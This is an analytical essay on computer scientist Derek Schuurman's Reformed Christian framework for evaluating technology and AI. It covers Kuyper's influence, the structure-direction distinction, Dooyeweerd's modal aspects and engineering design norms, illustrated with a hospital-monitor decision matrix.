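# Derek Schuurman's Reformed framework for judging technology and artificial intelligence

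## Technology as a human response to God

Derek C. Schuurman is a computer scientist at Calvin University who writes about how Christians should judge computing and artificial intelligence. He works in the Reformed tradition, the branch of Protestantism that goes back to John Calvin. Within it he belongs to neo-Calvinism, a movement that arose in the Netherlands in the decades around 1900 and holds that faith bears on every part of life and culture. His framework starts from the claim that people respond to God when they make and use tools. In his view, they work with possibilities that God put into the world and must answer for what they do with them. His judgements on particular technologies rest on this theological claim, so readers who do not share his faith may want to know how much of the later argument depends on it.

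### An engineer's question

Schuurman came to the subject from engineering. In his biography on Calvin University's website, he recounts growing up near Toronto, buying his first computer with money from a paper route and studying electrical engineering at the University of Waterloo. He then worked in industry, designing embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. He earned his doctorate in robotics and computer vision at McMaster University. According to the International Society for Science and Religion's profile of him, he used machine learning in that work. He taught for many years at Redeemer College in Ontario, spent 2015–16 as a visiting professor at Dordt College in Iowa and then moved to Calvin, where he now chairs the computer science department. In October 2026 he became the first director of the Calvin Center for Faith and Technology, according to the university's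 *Technology and the Reformed Philosophical Tradition*.

Schuurman's writing grew out of wondering, while he worked in industry, what his faith had to do with circuits. In an essay for Christian Scholar's Review, he recalls sitting in a cubicle and seeing no connection apart from talking about his faith with colleagues at lunch. The answers he later heard from Christian academics did not satisfy him. Some kept religion and engineering separate, so that a Christian engineer differed from any other only in giving part of their salary to missions. Others attached Bible verses to technical material, for example by having students calculate the buoyancy of Noah's ark or by reading a line in Job as a prediction of wireless telegraphy. Schuurman objects that this turns the Bible into a textbook, which it was never meant to be.

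Schuurman gave his own answer in *Shaping a Digital World* (2013), a short book on the theology of computer technology. He wrote *A Christian Field Guide to Technology for Engineers and Designers* (2022) with two other engineers, Ethan Brue and Steven VanderLeest. In 2026, he and VanderLeest contributed a chapter on engineering and technology to Dordt Press's *Creation Regained: Disciplinary Perspectives*. Calvin's list of his publications also includes a 2026 article in the journal *Christian Higher Education* on the challenges and opportunities of AI.

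Derek Schuurman often cites Egbert Schuurman, an unrelated Dutch philosopher, engineer and senator. Derek took from Egbert the term "technicism", meaning faith in technology as the saviour of the human condition.

### Kuyper and the biblical story

Abraham Kuyper, who began the neo-Calvinist movement, was a theologian and journalist who founded a university and became prime minister of the Netherlands. His best-known saying is that there is no "square inch" of human existence over which Christ does not cry "Mine!" He meant that people stand before God in farming, trade and science, and he was rejecting the idea that religion is confined to church, prayer and private morals. In *On Kuyper and Technology* (2020), Schuurman concludes that engineers' technical work is also a response to God.

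An obvious difficulty is that many of the people who build technology do not believe in God. Schuurman acknowledges that most of the accomplished engineers in Silicon Valley seem not to be Christians. Kuyper had similarly observed that regulars at the pub enjoyed electric light and heat while churchgoers still shivered in the dusk. He explained this by "common grace", the gifts that God gives to believers and unbelievers alike, and added that God will hold individuals and humanity as a whole responsible for how they use them. On this account, "response" describes the position everyone is in, whether they know it or not, rather than a conscious act of piety. The claim is therefore consistent, but no discovery about what engineers think or intend could count against it.

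Schuurman says he is uncomfortable with one of Kuyper's speculations, and he attributes it to the optimism of Kuyper's time. In the Gospel of John, Jesus tells his disciples that they will do "greater things" than he did. Kuyper speculated that science and technology might fulfil this promise, because a miracle helped particular people in one place, whereas medicine helps thousands in every country, century after century.

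Kuyper's principle extends faith to technology but doesn't specify what faith has to tell an engineer. For that, Schuurman turns to the Bible, which he reads in *Technology and the Biblical Story* (2017) as a single story with four parts: creation, fall, redemption and restoration. Creation includes everything God has ordained to be, even things people had yet to make, so computers were part of its "latent potential" from the start. The fall is the human disobedience in Genesis 3, which damaged all human activity, although Schuurman admits that it is hard to know exactly how a curse affects a transistor. Redemption is the work of Christ, which according to the letter to the Colossians reconciles "all things" to God, a phrase Schuurman takes to include technology. Restoration is God's renewal of the world at the end of the story. Schuurman points out that the Bible opens in a garden and closes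 in a city, and that the prophet Micah foresees people beating swords into ploughshares. He suspects that there will be computers in the new earth, though he says nobody can know what a world without sin will look like.

Neo-Calvinists call humanity's task within this story the cultural mandate. They base it on Genesis 1:28, where God tells the first humans to fill the earth, subdue it and rule over the animals, and Genesis 2:15, where God puts the man in the garden of Eden to cultivate and keep it. Schuurman reads "fill the earth" as a call not only to have children but also to unfold the possibilities of creation in music, farming, cooking and technology. The verse mentions only offspring, land and animals, so extending it to culture is an interpretation. An older Calvin textbook, *Creation, Fall, and Redemption of Technology*, supports this step by arguing that a command to develop culture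 implies that God had built the potential for culture into the world. Schuurman also concedes, in *Forming a Christian View of Computer Technology*, a paper from his Redeemer years, that people have used the mandate to justify plundering the earth, a reading that the instruction to "keep" the garden is meant to prevent.

The French sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul rejected this approach. He argued that creation gave people what they needed without labour before the fall, so technique had no purpose then and can only be a product of the fall. In *Technology and the Opening Chapters of Genesis*, Schuurman answers that the raw materials were already present. Genesis 2:12 mentions gold and onyx, and the soil of Eden may well have held sand, the source of silicon. This is weak support, because Ellul's argument was about need rather than materials. Brue, Schuurman and VanderLeest (2022)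 give a better reply in the opening chapter of the *Field Guide*, where they dispute that need drives invention at all. They write that delight in making something new, rather than survival or greed, produced the first flight and the first majestic cathedral. If they are right, there could have been technology even in a world without want.

### The definition of 1986

In the 1980s Calvin College convened a group of scholars, including Egbert Schuurman, to write *Responsible Technology* (1986), edited by Stephen Monsma. Derek Schuurman has used the book's definition ever since. It describes technology as "a distinct cultural activity in which human beings exercise freedom and responsibility". They do so "in response to God by forming and transforming the natural creation" and "with the aid of tools and procedures, for practical ends or purposes".

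Nearly every phrase in the definition excludes something. By calling technology a *cultural activity*, the group classed it with music and law, and no one thinks they must be for or against music as such. *Freedom and responsibility* come from how God gives the mandate in Genesis. Schuurman points to the scene in which God brings the animals to the man "to see what he would name them", giving him the task without a blueprint. *Forming and transforming the natural creation* means that people always start from something they did not make. *Tools and procedures* covers methods as well as hardware, so it includes computer programs, which are procedures. The *practical ends* separate technology from art, although the *Field Guide* blurs that distinction by describing the best technology as partly a product of art.

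Schuurman changed one phrase for computers. In *Shaping a Digital World* and his slides for the book, people "unfold the hardware and software possibilities in creation". The old wording suits a bridge or a dam better than software, because a programmer transforms very little of the natural world in the ordinary sense. The word "possibilities" lets creation include the laws of computation, which Schuurman had already described in his Redeemer paper as something God established and computer scientists explore.

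According to a review of his *Technology and Christianity*, Egbert Schuurman views technology as using "tools to give form to nature for human purposes", a definition that doesn't mention God and that an atheist could accept. The 1986 group added that someone is answerable for how nature is formed, and answerable to something beyond the wishes of the maker, the customer or the employer. A secular ethicist would accept that engineers are answerable to the people their work affects, but the claim that they answer to God requires theology. Calvin University has kept this reference to God in the short version on its *Faith and Technology* page, which retains "in response to God" but leaves out the tools, the natural creation and the practical ends.

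### Why the definition excludes determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that people can only go along with it. In his slides, Schuurman describes it as belief in "an autonomous force beyond our control", with the slogan "Resistance is futile". If determinists are right, the engineers who built a system could not have done otherwise, and it makes little sense to call their work a response, let alone a good or bad one. Determinism is therefore incompatible with the 1986 definition.

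This shows a conflict between the two views without showing which is true, and a determinist will say that the definition assumes freedom. The *Field Guide* comes closer to evidence with the story of powered flight. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had seventy thousand dollars, most of it public money, and an engine of more than fifty horsepower. His machine crashed into the Potomac in December 1903. A little over a week later the Wright brothers flew with twelve horsepower, having spent less than a thousand dollars of their own. Brue and colleagues credit the brothers' love of tinkering and the way they recast the problem, which they saw as less about getting into the air than about controlling the machine once it was there. The story supports the view that people's choices shape how an invention arrives, but it is much weaker evidence that the aeroplane might never have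 arrived. Several inventors were trying to build a flying machine at once, which is what a determinist would expect.

Many scholars reject determinism, as Schuurman does, but his theological reason is unusual. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg writes in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* that determinism swept the humanities and social sciences after the Second World War and that scholars have since largely abandoned it.

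Schuurman also avoids the opposite extreme, which the book chapter *Dramatic Tensions* calls voluntarism, the belief that people create technology freely and can make of it whatever they like. In his view, technology is a response to God, so people make it within limits they did not set. He includes problems that no program can solve, and others that would take impossibly long, among these limits of creation. He also thinks that tools influence their users, and he likes to quote John Culkin's line that we shape our tools and thereafter they shape us. For example, planners built cities around the car, and the car then separated the places where people live, work and worship. Such influence narrows people's choices but does not remove their responsibility.

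### Activity and artefact

A colleague, VanderLeest, then a professor of engineering at Calvin, made one of the more useful criticisms of the definition in *Two Tales of Technology* (2014), his review of *Shaping a Digital World* for the magazine *Books & Culture*. He wrote that he had always found the 1986 wording unsatisfying because it confines technology to the activity and leaves the results with the awkward name "technological artifact". In ordinary usage, the word refers to the results. People agree that a phone is technology, but they disagree about whether to call its maker an engineer, a designer or a technologist, and whether to call the work design, innovation or invention.

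VanderLeest preferred the philosopher Carl Mitcham's account in *Thinking through Technology* (1994). Mitcham distinguished four modes of technology: objects, activities (making and using), knowledge, and volition, meaning the will behind it. Objects and activities are external to the person, while knowledge and volition are internal. A navigation app, for example, involves the product on a phone (object), the work of writing it and the habit of following it (activities), its programmers' know-how (knowledge), and someone's wish to get people across town faster (volition).

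In practice, Schuurman uses both accounts. VanderLeest noted that he opens with Mitcham, turns to the 1986 definition when he discusses computers, and then calls devices "technology," as people commonly do. VanderLeest welcomed this. Schuurman does the same in the 2017 article, where he insists that technology is more than "widgets and artifacts" but elsewhere discusses at length how widgets affect people.

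The inconsistency is probably harmless, and there is a reason for it. Only people can respond, so a definition built on response has to be about what people do. But objects outlast the activity that produced them and have effects that their makers never considered. VanderLeest's example is the car, which embodies the value of individual travel at will, although its early inventors probably gave that no thought. Anyone who wants to hold designers to account must therefore be able to talk about the object, and Mitcham's four modes provide the vocabulary. But they include no one to whom the designer is answerable, so Schuurman also needs the 1986 definition.

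Despite his objection, VanderLeest has worked with Schuurman. In March 2016 he met Schuurman and Brue at Dordt, where the three agreed to write the *Field Guide*, according to its website. He also co-wrote the 2026 chapter with Schuurman.

Schuurman himself points to a larger gap. If technology is a response to God, he asked in 2017, how do we know how we ought to respond? The Bible does not mention computers, and he refuses to stretch verses to cover them. The cultural mandate to cultivate and keep is far too general to help choose between two designs for the same program. Sincerity is not enough either, since well-meaning engineers also build harmful things.

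## Structure and direction: whether technology is good, bad or neutral

To say how people should respond to God through technology, Schuurman has to explain what goes wrong when they respond badly. He takes this explanation from Al Wolters, an emeritus professor of religion at Redeemer, Schuurman's former college. Wolters wrote *Creation Regained* (1985; second edition 2005) to introduce the neo-Calvinist worldview. He does not claim its ideas are original and credits a line of thinkers that includes Kuyper and the Dutch philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd.

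### What sin leaves in place

Wolters distinguishes a thing's structure from its direction, which people often confuse when they call something good or bad. He uses "structure" to mean what a thing is because God created it that way, and "direction" to mean whether people turn it towards God's purposes or away from them. He argues that sin changes direction but cannot destroy structure, because it "neither abolishes nor becomes identified with creation". Muddled thinking, for example, is still thinking, and a broken relationship is still a relationship. Wolters compares sin to a parasite, which can do its host great harm but cannot live without one.

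If sin is a parasite on creation, redemption should remove the sin and keep the creation. David Naugle, in his course notes *Al Wolters, Creation Regained*, compares this to not burning down the barn to get rid of the rats. It also follows that people should not blame any part of creation for human misery. Wolters sees an "ingrained Gnostic streak" in those who do, a reference to ancient sects that thought the material world was evil. Naugle lists the body, food and technology among the things they wrongly blame.

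In *Technology and the Biblical Story*, Schuurman applies the distinction to a hard case, internet pornography. He argues that God created human sexuality and made computers possible, and that pornography distorts both gifts. He concludes that people should ask how they are directing technology rather than whether it is good or bad. His version of the distinction differs slightly from that of Wolters, who usually applies it to things that already exist, such as marriage. Schuurman locates structure in the *possibility* of a technology, which belongs to creation whether or not anyone has built it, and direction in how people develop that possibility.

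### Recyclable goods instead of faces

Schuurman's best illustration is a choice he made as a graduate student, which he recalls in an essay on ChatGPT for Christian Scholar's Review. Many researchers in image recognition were then working on faces. He found the problem technically attractive but saw that the work could be misused and posed many threats to privacy, so he chose to work on recognizing and sorting recyclable goods instead.

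Schuurman used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns of variation that account for most of the differences among a set of example images. A computer can then describe a new image with a handful of numbers and compare it with the examples. The same mathematics can be applied to faces or plastic bottles. In his account, the regularities that make the method work belong to the structure of creation. Direction depended on what he decided the system was for, and therefore which images it would learn from.

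Worries about misuse guided Schuurman's choice, and he says he only later recognised that it fitted the idea of structure and direction. He also calls his project "more redemptive" than face recognition. This ranks two uses of a technique but does not show that either is disobedient. In a conversation that Billington (2015) quotes, Wolters himself says he does not like the word "redeem" and would rather speak of professing "the claims of Christ in every area of life". A better way of recognising bottles may also help somebody else to recognise faces, so a researcher's choice of direction only partly determines how the technique is used.

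### Technology as saviour

In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicts that AI will give each child an "infinitely compassionate" tutor with unlimited patience and knowledge. He expects productivity growth to "accelerate dramatically" and thinks that AI will help with everything from "curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel". His case is stronger than the title suggests, because many people lack patient and knowledgeable help, and a machine that supplied it cheaply would do a great deal of good. Schuurman quotes Andreessen in *AI Won't Get Us to Heaven* (2025), an essay for Christianity Today, and wants many similar benefits, including higher crop yields, fewer traffic crashes and new drugs.

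Schuurman rejects trust in technology, which he calls technicism. He regards it as idolatry because people are looking to something created for what only the Creator can give. His biblical model is the Tower of Babel in Genesis 11, where the fault lay in the builders' aim of reaching heaven and making a name for themselves, not in the new way of making bricks that they used to pursue it.

In *A Confrontation with Technicism As the Spiritual Climate of the West*, Egbert Schuurman (1996) describes technicism as the "pretension of the autonomous man to control the whole of reality", where "autonomous" means that people acknowledge no authority above themselves. He traces it to Francis Bacon, who hoped that science would undo the effects of the fall, and to René Descartes, who saw man as "master and owner of nature". He also says technicists expect technology to solve even the problems that technicism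 has caused. An atheist could accept that last criticism and ask whether more technology is the right cure for pollution. The charge of idolatry requires belief in God, and it may not apply even to someone with high hopes for technology, who may expect AI to cure diseases without placing ultimate trust in it. It applies better to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wants people to merge with machines and has predicted that "there won't be mortality by the end of the twenty-first century".

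### Technology as a hostile power

Jacques Ellul believed that technology had escaped human control. In *Technology in a Christian-philosophical perspective*, Egbert Schuurman (1979) summarizes Ellul's view as saying that man is not technology's master but "its slave and its victim". Egbert disagrees, but he accepts much of the evidence for this view. He writes that many engineers believe they must make whatever they can make, and that industry creates artificial needs instead of serving real ones. He thinks these structures would go on doing damage for a long time even if everyone had a change of heart today.

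The English writer Paul Kingsnorth has extended this kind of fear to AI. In a Touchstone essay that Derek Schuurman quotes in Relevant's *The Problem With AI Is Deeper Than You Think*, Kingsnorth considers whether AI is a dark spiritual force. "Something is crawling towards the throne," he writes, and it comes "through our efforts and our absent-minded passions". Readers who do not believe in spirits can still take the second phrase seriously, because many people, each doing a small job for their own reasons, could together build something none of them chose.

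Egbert replies that technology is only relatively independent. People determine a computer's character, even though it runs by itself and so looks autonomous. He thinks Ellul starts from technology's runaway power and neglects its root, the human claim to autonomy. Egbert also denies that the Bible treats technology as evil, contrasting Babel with Noah's ark, a sign of salvation, and with the craftsmen Bezalel and Oholiab, whom God's Spirit inspired. Derek likewise writes that Christians should not demonise or reject AI, and quotes Wolters's remark that the Bible rejects every attempt to identify part of creation "as either the villain or the savior".

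This argument works better against Kingsnorth's dark force than against Ellul's machinery. Human pride may explain how a runaway process began, but that does not show that people can stop it now, and Egbert's concession about momentum suggests that stopping it would be very hard. Derek adds in the Christianity Today essay that no rogue machine can derail God's plans. That claim is about how history ends and does not address how much harm such a machine could do first.

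### Technology as a neutral tool

According to Feenberg's *On Guns and other Devices*, most people believe that technologies are neutral and merely serve human goals. He cites the American gun lobby's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates the view with a knife that one person uses to murder and another uses to peel an apple for someone who is starving. Miller notes that philosophers of technology now widely reject neutrality, but the view has some merit. Values move people to act, and nobody can find them by examining a piece of steel. The view also keeps the blame on people. Timothy Dalrymple defends a Christian version in *Redeeming Technologies*, published in The New Atlantis, writing that the fault lies "neither with the tools" nor with God, but with whoever devises a tool for evil or uses it that way.

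Schuurman cites two media critics against the view that technology is neutral. Neil Postman wrote that "embedded in every tool is an ideological bias", meaning that a tool inclines people to value one thing over another. Marshall McLuhan's phrase "the medium is the message" makes a similar point. In Schuurman's example, television matters more than any single programme because it turns everything it carries, including politics, into entertainment. His clearest case is the car, which separated home, work and church regardless of what drivers intended. This is enough to refute the claim that only the user's purpose matters. It is less clear whether it shows that the car itself contains a value, since a defender of neutrality can call the sprawl a side effect and argue that planners, rather than the car, put the church out of walking distance.

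Derek Schuurman's position can look like the view that technology is a neutral tool. If every technology has a good structure and people supply the direction, it is unclear what bias remains in the technology itself. Some of the wording invites this reading, including two statements that Dalrymple could agree with. Derek Schuurman asks whether people direct technology "towards uses" that bring them closer to what God intends, and Egbert Schuurman wrote in 1979 that technology does people good or harm depending on "man's motivation in his use of it".

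People who hold the neutral view regard the finished product as innocent. Derek Schuurman thinks the product already has a direction, because its makers chose some possibilities and closed off others, and he regards only the possibilities themselves as innocent. He settled the direction of his recycling project before it had any users. He also denies that algorithms and training data are neutral, since a system that learns from biased data can perpetuate injustice. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) discusses a secular counterpart, the idea that machines have political qualities and that people can judge them on these as well as on efficiency. If direction enters at the design stage, the tool is still not neutral, but Egbert's sentence about use is incomplete because it leaves out design.

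The terms "structure" and "direction" still don't describe unintended effects well. Schuurman defines direction as obedience or disobedience to God, but the first car makers were hardly disobeying God by failing to foresee that cars would contribute to the growth of suburbs.

### What the distinction can decide

It is also doubtful that anyone can separate a real product's structure from its direction. The structure of a face-recognition system presumably includes the regularities of human faces and the mathematics that lets a computer learn them. Its direction includes the photographs its makers collected, the errors they tolerate and the customers they had in mind. Without those choices there would be no product, so its structure and direction are harder to separate than the rats and the barn.

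Philosophers and theologians have raised this difficulty about creation in general. B. J. van der Walt reports two versions in his Afrikaans survey *Krisis in die Koers* (2008). The theologian Langdon Gilkey observed that people never encounter the divine order itself in history, and mostly encounter distorted forms of it. Stuart Fowler, who shares Wolters's philosophical tradition, wrote that people know God's law for creation "only in its ordering effects on the creation". They therefore have to infer structure from things that already have a direction. Schuurman can list the good possibilities that a product draws on, as he does with pornography, but he cannot observe them separately to measure how far the product departs from them.

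Schuurman also cannot tell from the distinction between structure and direction alone that something should not be built. Dalrymple's hard case is the nerve agent sarin. He says no one can thank God for sarin, although one can thank God for the intelligence behind it. In Wolters's terms, the chemistry is good and the weapon misdirects it. But anything people could build has a good structure in this sense, so a good structure is never a reason to build something. Schuurman sometimes argues as if it were. In the Relevant article he says that AI is part of creation's latent potential "and so" people should not reject it. Sarin is part of that potential too, so his conclusion also requires evidence that AI has good uses, which he offers elsewhere.

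Neither Egbert nor Derek Schuurman thinks people should make everything they can. Egbert writes that engineers "should not strive to do all things possible", and Derek approves of laws that ban uses such as mass surveillance. They can consistently say that a particular design has no acceptable direction, but they need norms to reach that judgement. The distinction between structure and direction supports only the conclusion that creation is not the source of whatever is wrong with the design.

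### Computers in the new creation

In his October 2025 Christianity Today essay, Schuurman describes asking his final-year students whether there will be harps in heaven. Many say yes. They are less sure about computers and AI, and many are convinced there will be no computers. Since harps and computers are both products of culture, he asks why only harps should last.

Schuurman argues from the statement in Colossians that God will reconcile "all things". If that means everything, he reasons, it includes every possibility in creation, including AI. He finds support in Isaiah 60, where the "ships of Tarshish" come to the restored Zion to honour God. He draws on the theologian Richard Mouw, who calls these ships "instruments of pagan commercial power" that become vessels of service. In Revelation 21, the kings of the earth bring their splendour into the new Jerusalem. Schuurman wonders whether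 aircraft carriers might float beside the ships of Tarshish, with drones overhead. He also quotes Wolters, who saw "no reason to doubt that computer technology and jazz music will survive, largely intact". Schuurman admits that this is speculation.

It follows from Schuurman's argument that AI, as a possibility, contains nothing God would have to destroy, and that computer science has the kind of lasting worth his students readily grant to music. But he insists that AI is not a route to heaven, since God builds the new Jerusalem and the job "is not subcontracted to us".

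However, his biblical images suggest different fates for actual machines. Isaiah's ships remain ships but serve a new purpose. Micah's swords, which Schuurman cites in his 2017 article, become ploughshares, so only the metal and the smith's skill carry over. The argument from "all things" supports the survival of possibilities, like those in the metal, but it cannot guarantee that products survive, because the same reasoning would put sarin in the new earth.

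### The dispute over creation order

The argument so far assumes that creation has an order and that people can know it well enough to tell good uses from bad. Jason Fout of Cambridge questioned part of this in a review of *Creation Regained*, which Bishop (2007) reprinted as *Creation Regained review in RRT*. He asked why Wolters chose "law" as his main word for God's relation to the world, when people often experience law as impersonal and sometimes as unjust. He also objected that Wolters explains how beliefs shape practices but neglects how practices shape people. The second objection matters more for technology, because devices form habits whatever their users believe. Schuurman in effect accepts it. He ends the 2017 article by saying that a worldview is not enough on its own, and he follows the philosopher James K. A. Smith in holding that habits and rituals shape what people love.

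Sharper criticism has come from reformational philosophy, the school that Dooyeweerd and his colleague D. H. T. Vollenhoven founded. Van der Walt recounts a dispute at a 1992 conference in Toronto. Hendrik Hart, who had once defended the idea of a creation order, argued that belief in a rigid and unchangeable order encourages conservatism and the abuse of power, and that compassion goes beyond order. Nicholas Wolterstorff agreed that people have often used "order" to justify oppression. He also denied that all brokenness comes from misdirected hearts, citing incurable disease. He proposed asking whether what happens in the state and other institutions promotes shalom, the biblical word for peace and well-being, instead of looking for definite norms for them. Elsewhere, Jacob Klapwijk complained that attention to creation's beginnings makes people look backwards and blinds them to suffering.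 He argued that they should also look to the future the prophets promised, which Schuurman does to some extent in his essay on the new creation.

Hare, one of the defenders, pointed out that many people have fought the status quo precisely because they believed in God's ordinances, and cited Kuyper. The Chaplins, also defenders, asked whether anyone would recognise suffering without an order that had been broken, and whether shalom also needs norms. Wolters has described a third position, in which God's order is constant but people must work out what it requires in their own time. He rejects both timeless "metaphysical entities" and "the relativist denial of all constants".

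Hart's charge of conservatism has little force against Schuurman, who welcomes new inventions as possibilities that creation always contained. Wolters's reply raises a harder problem for him, because people who have to formulate the norms may get them wrong, and a new technology gives them little experience to check against. At its 75th-anniversary conference in 2011, *The Future of Creation Order*, the Association for Reformational Philosophy considered whether one can still affirm "pre-given norms" while admitting that everyone sees them from a particular standpoint. Van der Walt defends the idea of a creation order but acknowledges that whoever formulates a norm may simply write in their own views. He asks whether people should rely on self-evidence, intuition or the light of Scripture to find the right norms, and leaves the question open.

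## From Dooyeweerd's aspects to design norms

Schuurman takes his norms from the philosophy of Herman Dooyeweerd (born 1894), who held that everything exists and functions in fifteen ways at once, which he called modal aspects. Each aspect has a kernel, a central meaning that sets it apart from the others. Christian engineers have turned eight of the aspects into norms for judging a design.

### Fifteen aspects of one machine

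A bedside computer that monitors a hospital patient can illustrate all fifteen aspects. The order and kernels below come from *Cosmonomic Philosophy* on dooy.info, a website that Andrew Basden compiles.

| Aspect | Kernel | The hospital monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Discrete quantity | It counts heartbeats |
| Spatial | Continuous extension | It takes up room beside the bed |
| Kinematic | Motion | A trace moves across its screen |
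| Physical | Energy and matter | Current flows through its circuits |
| Biotic | Life and vitality | It tracks the patient's vital functions |
| Sensitive | Feeling | Nurses hear its alarm |
| Analytical | Distinction | It separates dangerous rhythms from harmless ones |
| Historical or formative | Formative power | Engineers shaped it, and it changes how the ward works |
| Lingual | Symbolic representation | The figure 72 stands for a heart rate |
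| Social | Social intercourse | Staff and relatives talk around it |
| Economic | Frugality | It costs money and staff time |
| Aesthetic | Harmony | Its display is orderly or cluttered |
| Juridical | What is due | Patients have a claim to privacy |
| Ethical | Self-giving love | Nurses use it to care for someone |
| Faith | Faith and vision | People rely on it, perhaps too much |

The order matters because later aspects depend on earlier ones. The monitor cannot display a heart rate unless current flows through it. But Dooyeweerd denied that anyone could fully explain a later aspect in terms of an earlier one. A physicist could trace every current in the monitor without learning that 72 means beats per minute, or that the nurse who reads it owes the patient care. In his view, schools of thought had gone wrong by treating one aspect as the only one that matters, as rationalists did with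 the analytical aspect and historicists with the formative. Schuurman warns computer scientists against a similar temptation to reduce everything to data or algorithms.

Basden, who applies Dooyeweerd to information systems, finds support for irreducibility in programming. In *Die verstaan van artefakte verwant aan menslike aspekte*, he points out that developers who treat complex shapes purely as numerical coordinates can produce software that cannot handle a shape with a hole. But a programmer can fix this with a better data structure, which the computer still stores as numbers, and Basden accepts that developers can express the laws of one aspect in terms of another. His example shows that a crude translation causes errors, which is a weaker claim than that reality has fifteen irreducible aspects.

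Dooyeweerd thought that laws come before things and make it possible for them to exist, and that people discover these laws. The main rival view is that social rules grew out of the needs of creatures living in groups and might have turned out differently. Nothing about the monitor shows which view is right.

### Laws that hold and norms that people break

The physical aspect has laws that hold whatever anyone wants, so the monitor's battery runs down. The later aspects mostly have norms. A manufacturer can give the monitor a misleading display or sell patients' data, just as people can talk nonsense or refuse someone justice. According to dooy.info, people can break such norms but cannot set them aside, and trying to do so will have consequences.

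Schuurman draws the same distinction in his 2017 article, writing that technology relies on creational laws, which set the limits of what is possible, while norms concern how things ought to be and leave people free to respond. He expects creation to "push back" against those who ignore the norms. In Ransom Fellowship's text of the article, he repeats H. H. Farmer's warning that people who go against the grain of the universe will get splinters.

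Breaking a norm sometimes harms whoever breaks it. A company that exaggerates the accuracy of its patient monitors may lose customers, but it may also make a good profit while patients suffer the harm. Bad results are therefore an unreliable guide to which norm someone has broken, and people need a standard beforehand to recognise the results as bad.

### Eight norms for designers

Engineers derive a design norm from an aspect by asking what it would mean for a product to function well in that aspect. Schuurman and VanderLeest tabulated eight norms in "A Reformed Christian Perspective of Engineering and Technology", their chapter in *Creation Regained: Disciplinary Perspectives* (2026). Calvin University's *Summary of “Design Norms” for Technology*, a teaching sheet derived from their table, describes the norms as "based on the normative aspects of reality". The eight norms follow the order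 of Dooyeweerd's last eight aspects, though the sheet does not pair each norm with an aspect. The questions below condense those on the sheet.

| Aspect | Design norm | A question for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Cultural appropriateness | Does it relieve burdens and preserve what is good in the culture? |
| Lingual | Transparency | Are the documentation and the advertising clear and accurate? |
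| Social | Social norm | Does it displace real human relationships? |
| Economic | Stewardship | Does it use energy, money and time wisely over its whole life? |
| Aesthetic | Delightful harmony | Is it easy to understand and a pleasure to use? |
| Juridical | Justice | Is it biased, or easy to use for unjust purposes? |
| Ethical | Caring | Whom might it harm? |
| Faith | Trust | Is it dependable, and does it draw people's trust away from God? |

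For the hospital monitor, transparency would mean that a nurse can tell a failing heart from a loose sensor. A designer applying the social norm would ask whether nurses will visit patients less often once they can watch the numbers from a desk.

Dooyeweerd's aspects have stayed at fifteen, but the list of design norms has changed. In *Queries for the Design Norms*, Foster, Foster and Frisch (2024) count eight norms in *Responsible Technology* (1986) and nine in the *Field Guide* (2022). Schuurman's 2017 article lists seven, omitting the social norm. So does Calvin University's *Summary of Design Norms for Technology*, a version of the teaching sheet that refers readers to the *Field Guide*. The 2026 version of the sheet restores the social norm and adds questions about repair and unfair bias.

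The *Field Guide*'s ninth norm may be humility, although neither Foster and colleagues' abstract nor the teaching sheets name it. VanderLeest, who co-wrote the book, had already proposed this norm in *Justice and Humility in Technology Design* (2006), where he suggested that designers who accept their own fallibility would put more emphasis on reliability and user feedback. Humility has no corresponding aspect, so he must have found it outside Dooyeweerd's list. The analytical aspect, in turn, has no design norm, even though people can break the rules of good reasoning. The aspects seem to help engineers identify norms without determining how many there are.

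Schuurman has also developed some norms much further than others. In his 2014 review of *Shaping a Digital World* for Books & Culture, VanderLeest called the discussion "a bit light" on the historical, lingual, social, aesthetic and faith norms. He praised the treatment of justice, which covers the digital divide, surveillance and open-source software, and of the ethical norm, which covers video games, design for people with impaired vision and remotely operated weapons. Secular ethicists have also written a great deal about justice and harm. Schuurman's discussion is thin on most of the norms for which he would have had to rely more on his own tradition.

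### Putting numbers on the norms

Engineers often use a decision matrix to choose between designs. They weight each criterion, score every design on it, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results for each design. The criteria are usually technical or financial, such as speed and cost. In *Using Design Norms To Teach Engineering Ethics*, Ermer and VanderLeest (2002) proposed adding the design norms to these criteria. They hoped that students who found ethics vague would take it more seriously as part of a calculation.

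Suppose a hospital has to choose between two monitors. Monitor A is cheap and very accurate on average, but it measures blood oxygen less reliably in patients with dark skin. Monitor B costs more and works equally well for everyone. Two purchasing teams agree on each monitor's scores out of ten but weight them differently. The numbers are illustrative.

| Criterion | Score of A | Score of B | First team's weight | Second team's weight |
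|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 9 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Low price | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Transparency | 5 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Caring | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Justice | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

If the teams considered only accuracy and price, with weights of 6 and 4, monitor A would win by 90 to 68. With the norms included, the first team chooses monitor B by 74 to 66. The second team still chooses monitor A, by 76 to 71, even though it gave that monitor two out of ten for justice.

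The matrix usefully shows the teams' disagreement, but not whose weights are right. It also lets a low price compensate for injustice. That fits badly with Dooyeweerd, because if the economic and juridical aspects are irreducible to each other, it is unclear how a saving could be worth a certain number of points of justice. In Mei's *Design norms aim to shape students into thinking Christian engineers*, a 2022 article in the student newspaper, Calvin engineering student Isaac Timmer describes a report in which he found that e-cigarettes met nearly every norm "except for caring for other people". An e-cigarette could therefore score very well in a matrix, but Mei writes that, by the norms Calvin teaches, this one failure is a flaw in the whole design. Engineers could build that judgement into the method by rejecting any design that falls below a minimum score on any norm, though they would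 still have to decide where to set the minimum.

Schuurman wrote in *ChatGPT and the Rise of AI*, his 2023 essay for Christian Scholar's Review, that norms are "not simply reducible to algorithms". He was discussing which human roles machines should take over, not the matrix. His statement is compatible with the matrix if engineers treat the total as a record of judgements they have already made, but it conflicts with using the total to make the decision.

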